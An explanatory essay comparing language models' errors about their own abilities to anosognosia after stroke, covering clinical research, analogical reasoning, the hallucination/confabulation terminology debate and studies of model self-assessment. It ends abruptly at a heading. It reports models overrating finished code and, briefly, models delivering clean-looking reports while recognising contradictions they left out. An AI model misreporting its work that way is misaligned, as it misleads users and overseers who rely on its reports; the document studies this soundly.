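# Anosognosia as a model for AI self-assessment, and where the comparison fails

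## What anosognosia is, and why language models are compared to it

Anosognosia is a condition in which brain damage or disease makes a person unaware of their own disability. The best-studied form is unawareness of hemiplegia, the paralysis of one side of the body, which usually follows a stroke on the opposite side of the brain. Pia and Berti (2015), in *Anosognosia*, reproduce a conversation between a doctor and a patient whose left arm and leg are completely paralyzed. When the doctor asks why the patient is in hospital, the patient mentions having felt unwell. The patient also says, when asked, that they can move their left arm. The doctor then asks the patient to reach for the doctor's hand with that arm, waits a moment, and asks whether the patient has done it. The patient replies, "Yes, I have."

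Such a patient can be quite lucid. *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* (Shreeve, 1995) describes the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran examining Mrs. M., aged 76, several days after her stroke. She knows that she is in a hospital, that her daughter brought her there and that it is Tuesday afternoon. She tells him that she can use both hands. She points at a student with her right hand when he asks, but when he asks her to point with her left, nothing happens. He asks why she did not point, and she hesitates for the first time before answering, "Because I didn't want to."

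The French neurologist Joseph Babinski named anosognosia, from Greek words for "without", "disease" and "knowledge", at a meeting of the French Neurological Society on 11 June 1914. Descriptions of the condition go back at least to Seneca, who wrote to a friend about a woman who had gone blind without knowing it and kept asking to move elsewhere because the house was dark. According to Azouvi and Peskine's *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, Arnold Pick seems to have been the first to report unawareness of a left hemiplegia, in 1898. Babinski gave the syndrome a name and boundaries. When he asked one of his patients to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, as if he had been talking to somebody else. He considered whether such patients were pretending and decided that they were not. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) points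 out that he also excluded patients with dementia or profound cognitive loss. That choice still influences how the condition is understood.

Neurologists now use the term for unawareness of many other deficits, including blindness, memory loss and loss of language. They also often call this unawareness "denial". *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes* (McGlynn and Schacter, 1989) distinguishes two senses of that word. In the first, the patient does not acknowledge the deficit. In the second, the patient knows about it at some level and denies it as a psychological defence. This report uses the first sense unless otherwise noted.

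### Frequency and course

Published rates vary widely. Among the studies of right-hemisphere stroke that Azouvi and Peskine tabulate, one found anosognosia for hemiplegia in 7% of patients and another in 58%. Reviews also give different ranges. Pia and Berti give 20% to 50% of hemiplegic patients with right-hemisphere damage, while Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, give 15% to 54.1%. StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, a clinical reference article, gives only 10% to 18%, but for stroke patients with one-sided weakness in general. Rates also differ by the side of the stroke. In a Danish study of 566 unselected patients, the rate was 36% after right-hemisphere strokes and 9% after left-hemisphere ones.

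Part of the spread comes from where studies set the cut-off. The usual bedside scale, which Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986, runs from 0 to 3. Patients score 0 if they bring up the paralysis themselves, 1 if they mention it when asked about the strength of their limbs, 2 if they admit it only after the examiner demonstrates it, and 3 if they never admit it. A study that counts everyone above 0 as having anosognosia will include people who knew their arm was weak but were more worried about something else, such as pain. Beccherle and colleagues note this ambiguity in the scoring.

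The measured rate also depends on how long after the stroke patients are examined. One team examined consecutive patients two or three days after a right-hemisphere stroke and found anosognosia in 28%; a French group found it in 17% of patients in rehabilitation units. The method of questioning also affects the rate, because interviews work badly with patients who have lost language, as many do after a left-hemisphere stroke. When Gianna Cocchini and colleagues replaced the interview with drawings of everyday actions and a visual rating scale, they found more unawareness among left-hemisphere patients than interviews had detected. However, language problems do not explain the whole difference between the sides. Doctors can briefly disable one hemisphere by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies it. In one series of these injections, 30 of 31 people denied the resulting weakness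 of the left side, and 15 of 31 denied weakness of the right.

In most patients the condition is brief. Roland Vocat and Patrik Vuilleumier's group found it in 32% of their patients at three days, 18% at one week and 5% at six months. Antoniello and Gottesman, in *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, studied 29 patients in the first days after a right-hemisphere stroke and re-examined 22 of them within a week. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) now acknowledged the paralysis, though four of those fifteen still claimed to have moved the arm when asked to move it. Seven of the original 29 had no second examination, so the recovery rate for the whole group could be higher or lower. Awareness can also come and go within a day.

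Some cases last far longer. Babinski's two patients remained unaware for months. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a 63-year-old man who, five weeks after his stroke, could not understand why nobody would help him get up and walk. When asked whether he could move his left hand, he took hold of it with his right and shook it vigorously.

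### What the comparison draws on

Patients deny their paralysis with striking confidence, and they seem sincere, because they will act on the denial. Ramachandran offered Mrs. M. and two other anosognosic patients a choice between a small reward for a one-handed task, such as screwing a nut onto a bolt, and a larger one for a two-handed task, such as tying a bow. They chose the two-handed task in 15 of 16 trials. Two patients with the same paralysis who knew about it chose the one-handed task without hesitation. The experiment is tiny, but it counts against the idea that the anosognosic patients were merely refusing to admit what they knew and could use when it mattered.

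The patient in the opening conversation is less typical than textbooks suggest. Of Antoniello and Gottesman's 29 patients, all of whom met the criteria for anosognosia, only nine claimed to have grasped the examiner's hand with the paralysed one. Thirteen admitted that the arm had not moved, and the other seven gave no answer that the researchers could classify. A patient can evidently admit that one attempt failed and still maintain that the arm works, so a judgement about an ability in general may differ from a judgement about a particular attempt.

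Patients also explain a failure to use the paralyzed arm by saying that they are tired or not interested. One of Ramachandran's patients blamed arthritis, and another said she had never been very ambidextrous. Such explanations would often be reasonable if the arm worked. Neurologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false account without intending to deceive.

People with anosognosia can still reason well about other matters. In 1924 the French physician Joltrain described a woman whose doctors had known her for some time before her stroke because she had diabetes and high blood pressure. They could find no change in her apart from the unawareness. Patients may also reason logically from a bizarre belief. One of Bisiach's patients insisted that his own left hand belonged to the examiner. Asked whether he had ever seen a man with three hands, he replied that a hand is the end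 of an arm, and that since the doctor had three arms he must have three hands. But whether reasoning appears preserved depends partly on which patients are counted. Babinski had excluded patients with dementia, whereas all ten patients in a 1949 series reviewed by McGlynn and Schacter had severe intellectual impairment.

Patients can also be unaware of one deficit while aware of others. In the 1930s von Hagen and Ives saw a 76-year-old woman who knew that her memory was failing and that her left arm was paralysed, but denied that anything was wrong with her left leg. *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2023) cites a study of 57 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Ten knew about their weakness but not about their spatial neglect, a failure to notice things on one side, and two had the opposite pattern. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical,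 and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, takes such cases as a sign that the brain may monitor different functions separately, at least in part, so that damage can disrupt the monitoring of one function and spare the others.

### How a language model is trained and how it answers

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to come next. It does this using its weights, a set of numbers that runs to many billions in the biggest models. Developers set these numbers through training. In the first stage, called pretraining, they run the model over an enormous body of mostly human writing. At each point the model assigns probabilities to the next word or fragment of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the word or fragment that came next would have been a little more probable. After enough of this, a model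 can continue almost any kind of document in the voice of almost any kind of writer.

Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample replies, on judgements about which of two replies is better, and on tasks such as programming and mathematics where software can check the result. Much of the assistant's helpful and usually rather confident tone comes from this stage.

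After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use. A conversation does not alter them, but it does change the contents of the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents or tool results, and whatever the model has already written. The model generates its reply one fragment at a time, and each fragment joins the context before the model computes the next. Many current models also write out some reasoning before the answer. A failure that appears in the context can therefore influence what the model writes afterwards. Once the conversation is over, the failure has no further effect unless software saves a record of it and feeds that into a later context, or the developers train the model again.

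To ask a model for a self-assessment is to put a question about its own ability into that context, such as whether it can multiply two eight-digit numbers without a calculator, or how likely its last answer is to be correct. The model produces its reply by the same procedure it would use to name the capital of Peru. The reply might reflect what the pretraining text contained about computers, the sort of claim that post-training rewarded, or something in the model's processing that tracks how hard the task really is, and the wording alone does not show which.

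Testing can at least show whether the answer is right. A tester collects the model's predictions over many tasks, has it attempt them all, and subtracts the actual success rate from the predicted one to get the self-assessment gap. A model that predicted success on 80 tasks out of 100 and completed 55 would have a gap of plus 25 percentage points, an overestimate. A negative gap means an underestimate. Clinicians make a similar comparison with Cocchini's drawings. Patients rate how well they could perform each action, caregivers rate them on the same actions, and the difference between the scores measures the severity of the anosognosia.

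### The comparison and its four assumptions

People apply the term anosognosia to language models because a model may take on a programming job it cannot do, report it as finished, and, when the user points out that the program does not run, give a plausible explanation unrelated to the actual fault. In the same conversation, it may analyse a contract well and correctly state that it has no access to the user's screen. An experiment on quantization (storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision) also uses the term.

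A stronger argument than the resemblance between two conversations is that anosognosia shows an otherwise lucid speaker can be wrong about their own abilities. Ramachandran could not infer anything about Mrs. M.'s arm from the fact that she knew the date. Begging her for an honest answer would not have helped, since by every sign she was already giving one. If whatever produces a model's statements about its abilities is also poorly connected to whatever determines its performance, then a confident and coherent self-assessment is poor evidence of ability, instructions to be honest will not fix it, and someone else has to run the test. This would apply to a very capable model as much as to a weak one, because patients with anosognosia keep their general competence and still misjudge the ability they have lost.

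Calling the model's condition anosognosia, however, assumes more than a poor connection. It assumes a self-model, a stored picture of one's own abilities used to predict one's performance, that was once accurate but is now out of date. StatPearls traces the disorder to this failure to update the self-image. The term also assumes an injury that took away both an ability and the means of noticing its loss. It assumes a felt body, with limbs that normally supply sensations of position and movement. Finally, it assumes that the same patient cannot move the arm, does not know this, and answers the doctor.

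## When a conclusion about patients can be carried over to models

Someone arguing by analogy notes that two cases are alike in some respects and infers that a further fact about one also holds for the other. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way for life on other planets. Like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" that they should have inhabitants too. Arguments from anosognosia have the same form. Patients and language models both make confident, coherent and false statements about what they can do. Pleading with patients for honesty does not help, for example, so someone infers that pleading with models does not help either.

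### Which similarities count

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) explains the usual vocabulary for analogies, which comes from John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. Known similarities, such as the fluent speech of both patients and models, form the positive analogy. Known differences, such as the patient's paralysed arm, form the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the first case that may or may not have a counterpart in the second. Whether a model stores anything like an estimate of its own abilities is neutral, at least at first. An argument by analogy always tries to establish a feature from the neutral group, because the similarities and differences in the other two groups are already known.

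Counting the similarities between patients and models does not show whether a conclusion about one applies to the other. The astrobiologist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes and suggested that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is weaker for Mars today than for early Mars, despite the closer resemblance.

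Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known similarities and the feature to be inferred. She also rejected an analogy if the two cases were known to differ in a property essential to the first. For instance, physicists had modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid, and conservation of the fluid is central to that theory. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy no longer met her standard.

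Bartha thinks both requirements are on the right track but too strict. The first would rule out Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed rods would attract lightning. Franklin reasoned that lightning shared twelve other properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between those twelve and the thirteenth. The second seems to rule out a good conjecture in geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The conjecture is good even though rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, which seems like an essential difference. Whether a difference is essential depends on the particular conclusion being drawn.

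Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, holds that a good analogical argument must articulate a clear relationship that is capable of generalization. The argument must state how the known similarities are connected to the further feature in the first case, and there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the second. The second requirement fails if a known difference between the cases affects something the connection depends on. Bartha calls such a difference a critical disanalogy. With the rectangles, one would write out the proof, list what it uses, and check whether any of it is missing in three dimensions. Even an argument that meets both requirements may show only that its conclusion deserves investigation.

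### A test in three steps

Conclusions about anosognosia rest on an explanation of the patients' behaviour rather than on a proof. To decide whether a conclusion carries over to a model, one states it, lists the facts about patients on which it rests, and checks whether each fact holds for the model. If any fact does not hold, the conclusion does not carry over, however strong the resemblance between model and patient. If nobody knows whether a fact holds, the conclusion is a hypothesis about the model.

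When a patient with anosognosia says that their arm works, their word is no evidence that it does, so the doctor should test the arm. This conclusion rests on two facts. The patient would say the arm works whether or not it was paralysed, and the doctor can check without relying on the patient's opinion, by asking for a movement and watching.

A model, like a patient with anosognosia, can fail to report a change that a direct test would reveal. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) quantized four open-weight models from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4. They then asked the models, in 240 variants, whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized and what their bit-width was. The 8-bit versions' answers did not differ meaningfully from those of the 16-bit originals. Some 4-bit versions reported quantization more often, but this varied so much across models and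 methods that the researchers attributed it to general deterioration. Inspecting the weights is therefore a better way to learn a model's bit-width than asking the model. Similarly, one can find out whether a model can write a certain program by having it write the program and then running it.

The first fact may not hold either. Izawa and colleagues cite earlier work in which models showed calibrated knowledge of their own capabilities. If a model predicts success more often on tasks it goes on to pass than on tasks it fails, its predictions are some evidence of its ability, so the check has to be made for the ability in question.

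This argument uses none of the four assumptions behind the word "anosognosia". If Mrs. M.'s arm had been paralysed from birth and she had always believed that it worked, her doctor would still need to test it. A driver whose fuel gauge is stuck at "full" has the same reason to use a dipstick, although the gauge has no body, no injury and no picture of itself. Because the inference also holds for fuel gauges, it depends very little on neurology. The patients add a warning that a person's good sense on other subjects does not make their answer about the arm reliable.

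Izawa and colleagues also tested a clinical inference that depends on more conditions. Some patients regain awareness of their paralysis after watching a video of themselves, so the researchers put a model's own earlier answers into its context window and repeated the questions. The models showed no consistent improvement. This may be because a video helps only if it shows the failure. A motionless arm is easy to see, but the models' answers contained hardly any trace of the damage. A simple classifier that sorted the answers into 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The same kind of classifier worked almost perfectly on the models' internal activations, so the damage did leave a trace there. The experiment does not settle what happens when the evidence is visible, as when a program crashes and the error message enters the context of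 the model that wrote the program.

Checking the facts may also lead to a different clinical term. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes models that worked together on a job and delivered clean-looking reports although the material contained contradictions. The models' own words showed that they had recognised the contradictions, so the paper was right to drop the obvious term, "anosognosia". It prefers "anosodiaphoria", which neurologists use for patients who know about a deficit but are unconcerned by it. That term is still a loose fit, because the defect was in the material and not in the models' own abilities.

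### The dispute over "hallucination" and "confabulation"

Clinical words for machine errors are older than chatbots. Von Csefalvay (2025), in *Just noise in the neurons*, tentatively traces "hallucination" to a 2000 paper by Baker and Kanade on software that enlarges pictures of faces by inventing the missing pixels. People later applied the word to false statements by language models, and psychiatrists objected. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a hallucination is a sensory experience without a stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", which they define as producing incorrect details that are "not recognized as such". They add that confabulation often accompanies unawareness of deficits, especially after strokes on the right side of the brain.

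Smith and colleagues write that when damage weakens the right hemisphere, the left predominates and tends to judge the self too optimistically. They liken a language model to this unchecked left hemisphere and a human supervisor to the missing right one. The three steps separate their advice, that humans should supervise models, from the anatomical argument for it. That argument depends on two hemispheres dividing the work and one being lost, and a language model has no such pair. It also doesn't fit all patients, since some people develop anosognosia after left-hemisphere strokes. Human supervision remains sensible, but only because models make false statements with confidence, which was already known without the comparison to hemispheres.

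De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues are more cautious in a later psychiatric paper, *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026). They also choose "confabulation" for text models, though they find "hallucination" more fitting for speech-recognition systems that transcribe words nobody spoke. They see a likeness in behaviour, since patients and models both fill gaps with plausible material and make more errors when asked leading questions, but they say the mechanisms are fundamentally different. They still think ideas for treatment may carry over. Therapists teach patients who hallucinate to ask whether an experience makes sense and whether other people share it, and de Boer and colleagues see counterparts in consistency checks, source lookups and models that criticise each other's answers.

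Whether a treatment for patients carries over to models depends on why it works. A second opinion catches an error when the second party does not make the same one, whatever caused the error. A treatment that repaired a patient's damaged memory would depend on the cause, so its success in patients would not show that it could work in models. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) overlooks this limit when it calls the parallel between model errors and the confabulation of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, formal and "not metaphorical". Its table lists the root cause as damage to the hippocampus in patients and as architecture in models. Because of that difference, we cannot infer causes or cures in one from the other, though both may still need an outside checker.

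In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject both words, even as metaphors. They argue that a metaphor fails if its two domains are too dissimilar, if nobody can map one onto the other, or if the domain it borrows from is itself unclear, and that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are, but they generally agree that hallucinations are conscious experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots have those. Hallucinations also belong to perception, whereas chatbots make their mistakes in producing language, which cognitive scientists class as a kind of action.

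Pantsar and Fabry argue that "confabulation" has too many meanings. Even if it is narrowed to false memories, they say, the term doesn't fit a chatbot, which has no personal past to misremember. People also seem to confabulate to make sense of events that matter to them, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence of that in chatbots. They make these arguments in their 2024 preprint. In the abstract of the version in the journal *Synthese* (2026), they name only "hallucinating" and "bullshitting" as their targets.

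The technical literature supports the complaint that "confabulation" has too many meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) reserves the word for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a model that sometimes names the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a similar but incorrect one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the word for a model that gives the incorrect output no matter what anyone changes, short of training it further. An engineer who read that a model "confabulates" could not tell whether asking the question several times would expose the error.

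The same complaint applies to "anosognosia", since changing the cut-off on Bisiach's scale is enough to change who has it. Saying that a model has anosognosia is therefore uninformative until the writer says what conclusion they draw from it. The objection about perception and action fails, because anosognosia shows in what patients say and choose, and a model's self-assessment is also something it produces. The objection about consciousness is the most serious. It rules out any conclusion that depends on how an arm feels, and it makes even "unaware" a doubtful word, since a stone is unaware of everything and nobody would diagnose it with anosognosia. Patients and models can still share a false self-assessment.

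But Pantsar and Fabry judge each metaphor as a whole, and Bartha's example of the boxes is a reason to judge arguments one at a time. A metaphor that describes chatbots poorly overall may still support a sound inference. Pantsar and Fabry do suggest that the failure of three mental metaphors is inductive evidence against borrowing more from the human mind to describe chatbot mistakes, which is a fair reason to put the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a fourth. They also ask what such words add to plain ones like "inaccurate" or "wrong". The name "anosognosia" adds little to "wrong about its own abilities", but the clinical research behind it can still suggest experiments, as it did with the replayed answers.

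Others have defended the use of metaphor or looked for a better one. According to *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Gunkel and Coghlan accept figurative language and find "hallucinate" and "confabulate" more apt than "bullshit". Hicks, Humphries and Slater use "bullshit" for text produced without concern for its truth. Mills and Angell propose "AI mirage", which, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), moves the illusion from the system to its users. A mirage would be a poor substitute for anosognosia because it describes a user who trusts a model too much and doesn't cover the model's own false report, which is what needs explaining.

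Von Csefalvay objects to describing model errors as pathology at all, because a language model can produce a false sentence when nothing inside it has broken and it is doing exactly what its training prepared it to do. In a footnote, von Csefalvay calls "confabulation" just as bad a term as "hallucination". Von Csefalvay also worries about responsibility, because people excuse errors that come from illness. This worry applies directly to anosognosia. Nobody blames Mrs. M. for what she said about her arm, but a company can be blamed for selling a model with false beliefs about its own abilities built into its answers.

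If von Csefalvay is right, several clinical inferences do not carry over to models. There is no lesion to look for, no earlier function to restore, and no reason to expect the problem to clear up within weeks, as it does in most patients. The simple conclusion about testing still holds, because a model that works exactly as trained can be wrong about whether it can multiply two eight-digit numbers. Von Csefalvay's objection is also weaker for some models than for others. Developers reward correct answers in post-training, so by their standard a false answer may well be a failure. The objection is weaker still for quantized models, because quantization degrades a system that worked better before. Even so, Izawa and colleagues think that patients have lost monitoring circuits that language models probably never developed.

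## The self-model that was accurate before the injury

A week before her stroke, Mrs. M. could presumably use both hands and would have said so if asked. Days after the stroke, she still said she could, but she was wrong. On the clinical account, her opinion of her arm did not change when the stroke impaired it.

In this account, the earlier self-model explains why patients make this particular false claim. They say that the arm works because it did for decades. It also explains why much else they say about themselves is correct, since a stroke does not change a patient's name or family. Above all, it explains why patients overestimate their abilities. A stroke takes abilities away and adds none, so the old self-model errs toward optimism. The earlier self-model does not explain why the patient keeps the belief when the arm fails to move. That requires a second fault, in whatever should have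 detected the failure.

Doctors hardly ever measure how accurately patients judged their own abilities before the injury, because they can safely assume that a healthy woman of 76, for example, knows she can lift her left arm. That assumption isn't safe for a language model, so someone has to check whether the model knew what it could do.

### Why one measurement is not enough

Suppose a researcher had asked a patient, the week before the stroke, how many times in 100 they could raise their left arm on request. The patient predicts 95 and manages 95. After the stroke, the patient still predicts 95 but manages none. The self-assessment gap, predicted minus actual, has risen from 0 to +95 percentage points. The table compares this patient with two models. All the figures are invented.

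| Invented case | Earlier: predicted / actual | Earlier gap | Now: predicted / actual | Gap now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient after a stroke | 95% / 95% | 0 | 95% / 0% | +95 |
| Model that never had the ability | 95% / 0% | +95 | 95% / 0% | +95 |
| Model that became more confident in training | 0% / 0% | 0 | 95% / 0% | +95 |

A tester needs earlier figures as well as current ones to tell these cases apart. The patient's gap between prediction and performance grew because performance fell by 95 points while the prediction did not change. In the model that became more confident, the gap grew because the prediction rose by 95 points while performance did not change. In the model that never had the ability, neither changed, so it has no earlier accuracy to restore.

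The gap is also only an average. If a model predicts a 50% chance of success on every task and passes half of them, its gap is zero, but its predictions don't distinguish the tasks it will pass from the ones it will fail. Researchers call the ability to make this distinction discrimination, and measure it with a score called AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

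### Which way the errors run

Most studies of current models measure the gap between self-assessment and actual ability only once, so they can test whether models overestimate themselves as patients do but cannot show how the gap arose.

The largest overestimates come from programming. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models at the start of 2026. Each attempted 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software problems whose solutions change about four files on average. A second copy of the same model then read each finished solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. Gemini's average estimate was 77%, but only 22% of its solutions worked, a gap of 55 points. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT, and 61% and 27% for Claude. The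 estimates barely separated good solutions from bad ones, with AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58.

Judging a finished solution is partly a test of code review, and a reviewer can overrate anyone's code. On 25 tasks, Gemini's average estimate was 91% for GPT's solutions and 72% for its own. But Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before any work had begun, and these were far too high as well, with Gemini's averaging 99%. When the prompt told the reviewing copy to look for bugs first, the three gaps shrank by 13 to 15 points but stayed positive. It is hard to see these estimates as readings from one fixed, stored belief.

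*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2026) likewise found that every model tested was overconfident, although most predicted their own successes better than chance. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but they were poor because the estimates were too high. Mrs. M. did much the same when she chose the two-handed task for the larger reward.

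The clinical pattern holds up to this point but begins to break down with images. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested models that take pictures as well as text. Before a model answered anything, they described a kind of task to it, such as counting objects or reading charts, showed it two examples and asked how many of 100 new questions it would get right. Of 26 open-weight models, 23 overestimated their accuracy. The average prediction was 84% and the average result was 72%. The strongest proprietary models underestimated their accuracy, Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 18.

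Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 must have predicted 82% at most. That is less than the average prediction of the weaker open models, so the errors cannot be explained entirely by all models giving much the same stock answer, which would be too high for weak models and too low for strong ones.

Models can understate their factual knowledge by a wider margin. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can reliably say which past events it already knows, because "forecasting" a known event doesn't test forecasting. Its benchmark, FinDendro, was built from 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one set of questions, the model had to pick the right value from a short list. In another, it also had to say whether it knew the value or was guessing.

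Qian and colleagues set aside questions that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. GPT-5 answered 76% of the remaining 1,340 facts correctly, but their breakdown implies that it claimed to know only about 45% of them, a shortfall of some 30 points. It claimed to know 38% of all 2,226 facts, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 76%.

Some of that shortfall is harmless, because a model that truthfully says "I do not know" can still guess correctly from a list. Guessing alone would score about 27% here. But GPT-5 did much better than that on the facts it said it didn't know. It got 75% of them right for the period that its training covered well, compared with 33% for later dates. In one case it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then answered $55.51, which was correct.

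The understatement was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 answered 59% of the questions correctly but its self-reports put the figure at 5%. The self-reports of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also too low. As with the images, the overestimates came from the weaker models. Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports were slightly too high, and two small Qwen models answered 36% or 37% of the facts correctly when their self-reports put the figure at about 70%.

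The most recent models seem to underestimate their general ability too. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally tell them. They could name their family, such as Claude, but not their tier or version. Variengien also asked models to place themselves on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, so the size of the error is less certain than its direction.

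Variengien suspects that models form their picture of themselves mainly from outside evidence, such as descriptions of earlier AI systems in the training text, and hardly at all from their own performance. If so, that picture could well be out of date, as a patient's is. But while a patient overestimates because they have lost an ability, a model would underestimate, because each generation can usually do more than the last. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an older model passed 40% of a set of tasks and a new one passes 70%. If the new model has absorbed the older one's reputation, it will predict 40%, a gap of −30 points.

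That explanation does not cover the programming results, in which fairly recent models were far too optimistic. The three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are older than Claude Fable 5.2, and fixing a large program is a very different task from recalling a share price or placing oneself on an index. Nobody has yet run all of these tests on the same models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the model, the task or the form of the question.

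We therefore can't assume in general that a model will overestimate itself. It is still sensible to expect this on long programming jobs and from small models. Elsewhere, someone who expects overestimation will correct in the wrong direction. For example, marking down GPT-5's claims about share prices would make them less accurate. A safety tester who expects overconfidence might also accept "I can't do that" without testing it, though it needs testing as much as "I can".

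### What models do know about themselves

Models' self-assessments can still be informative. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced a measure called P(IK), the probability that "I know". Kaddour and colleagues report that the paper showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly.

Later experiments support this. GPT-5 claimed to know too little in the FinDendro test, but its claims were still informative. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it claimed not to know. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83% and 34%. Some of the gap between claimed and disclaimed facts could come from the models' knowledge that older events are easier, but a smaller gap remained when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period.

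Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models could use their own confidence strategically. The tests did not rely on self-reports and drew on research on animals, which cannot be interviewed. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence that they could judge whether they would answer a question correctly and anticipate what their answer would be.

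Such results do not require a model to observe its own states, because it may predict its successes simply by having learned that some questions, such as those about obscure share prices, are hard. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments on a more demanding ability, in which researchers insert a concept into a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices. Shiller found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case that models observe their own states.

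Kim and Moon tried to separate these two kinds of knowledge. Some kinds of visual task are hard for every model, so a model can predict its results fairly well without any information specific to itself. Most models did not predict even these shared difficulties well. When Kim and Moon compared kinds of task in pairs, the open models' predictions identified the one they were worse at in 52% of cases, which is about chance. The average accuracy of the other models identified it in 94%. A good overall estimate could hide this problem. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% on average and scored 87%, but its lowest prediction was for finding details in high-resolution images, where it scored 94%.

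Kim and Moon then asked whether a model's predictions tracked where it was stronger or weaker than other models. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the open models averaged 0.12, a very weak relation. The probabilities that the models gave to the fragments of their own answers as they wrote them were a better guide, scoring 0.26 even when averaged over only five questions of each kind. For GPT-6.1 Terra, these probabilities scored 0.49 over all the questions, while its stated predictions scored −0.45. The processing that produced the answers evidently contained information about the model's weaknesses that its stated predictions did not reflect.

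Training can bring some of this information out. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) asked ten open-weight models how likely they were to answer various multiple-choice questions correctly. The models' estimates had almost no correlation with their actual accuracy (0.04). Yax and colleagues then trained the models to predict their accuracy, using questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The correlation rose to 0.73 on topics held back from training.

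Part of that increase may come from a change in method. Before training, the researchers read the number the model wrote. Afterwards, they read a value from a probe, a small added component that takes the model's internal activity as input. The trained version also could no longer answer the questions itself, so it predicted the original model's performance.

The more interesting result is what the models had learned. Yax and colleagues compared the trained predictions with two quantities. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours any one option, right or wrong:

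consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Consistency is 0 if a model gives four options 25% each, and 1 if it gives one option 100%. A model that is confidently wrong has high consistency but low accuracy. For example, if it gives 97% to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three options, including the correct one, its consistency is about 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

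The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to unfamiliar subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and only for questions close to those they had trained on. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on other arithmetic questions, but on medicine and general science their predictions tracked consistency instead. One model, trained and tested on medical questions from different specialities, predicted high accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose the wrong answer.

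Those questions matter most for the comparison with patients. A patient who hesitated about the arm would be easier to help than one who is sure that it works. Checking for consistency helps when a model wavers between answers, but it gives no warning when the model is firmly mistaken. Yax and colleagues argue that such errors may be impossible to detect from the inside, because a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiments used fairly small models that answered without writing out their reasoning, so larger models that reason first may do better.

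### Whether there is an accurate state to restore

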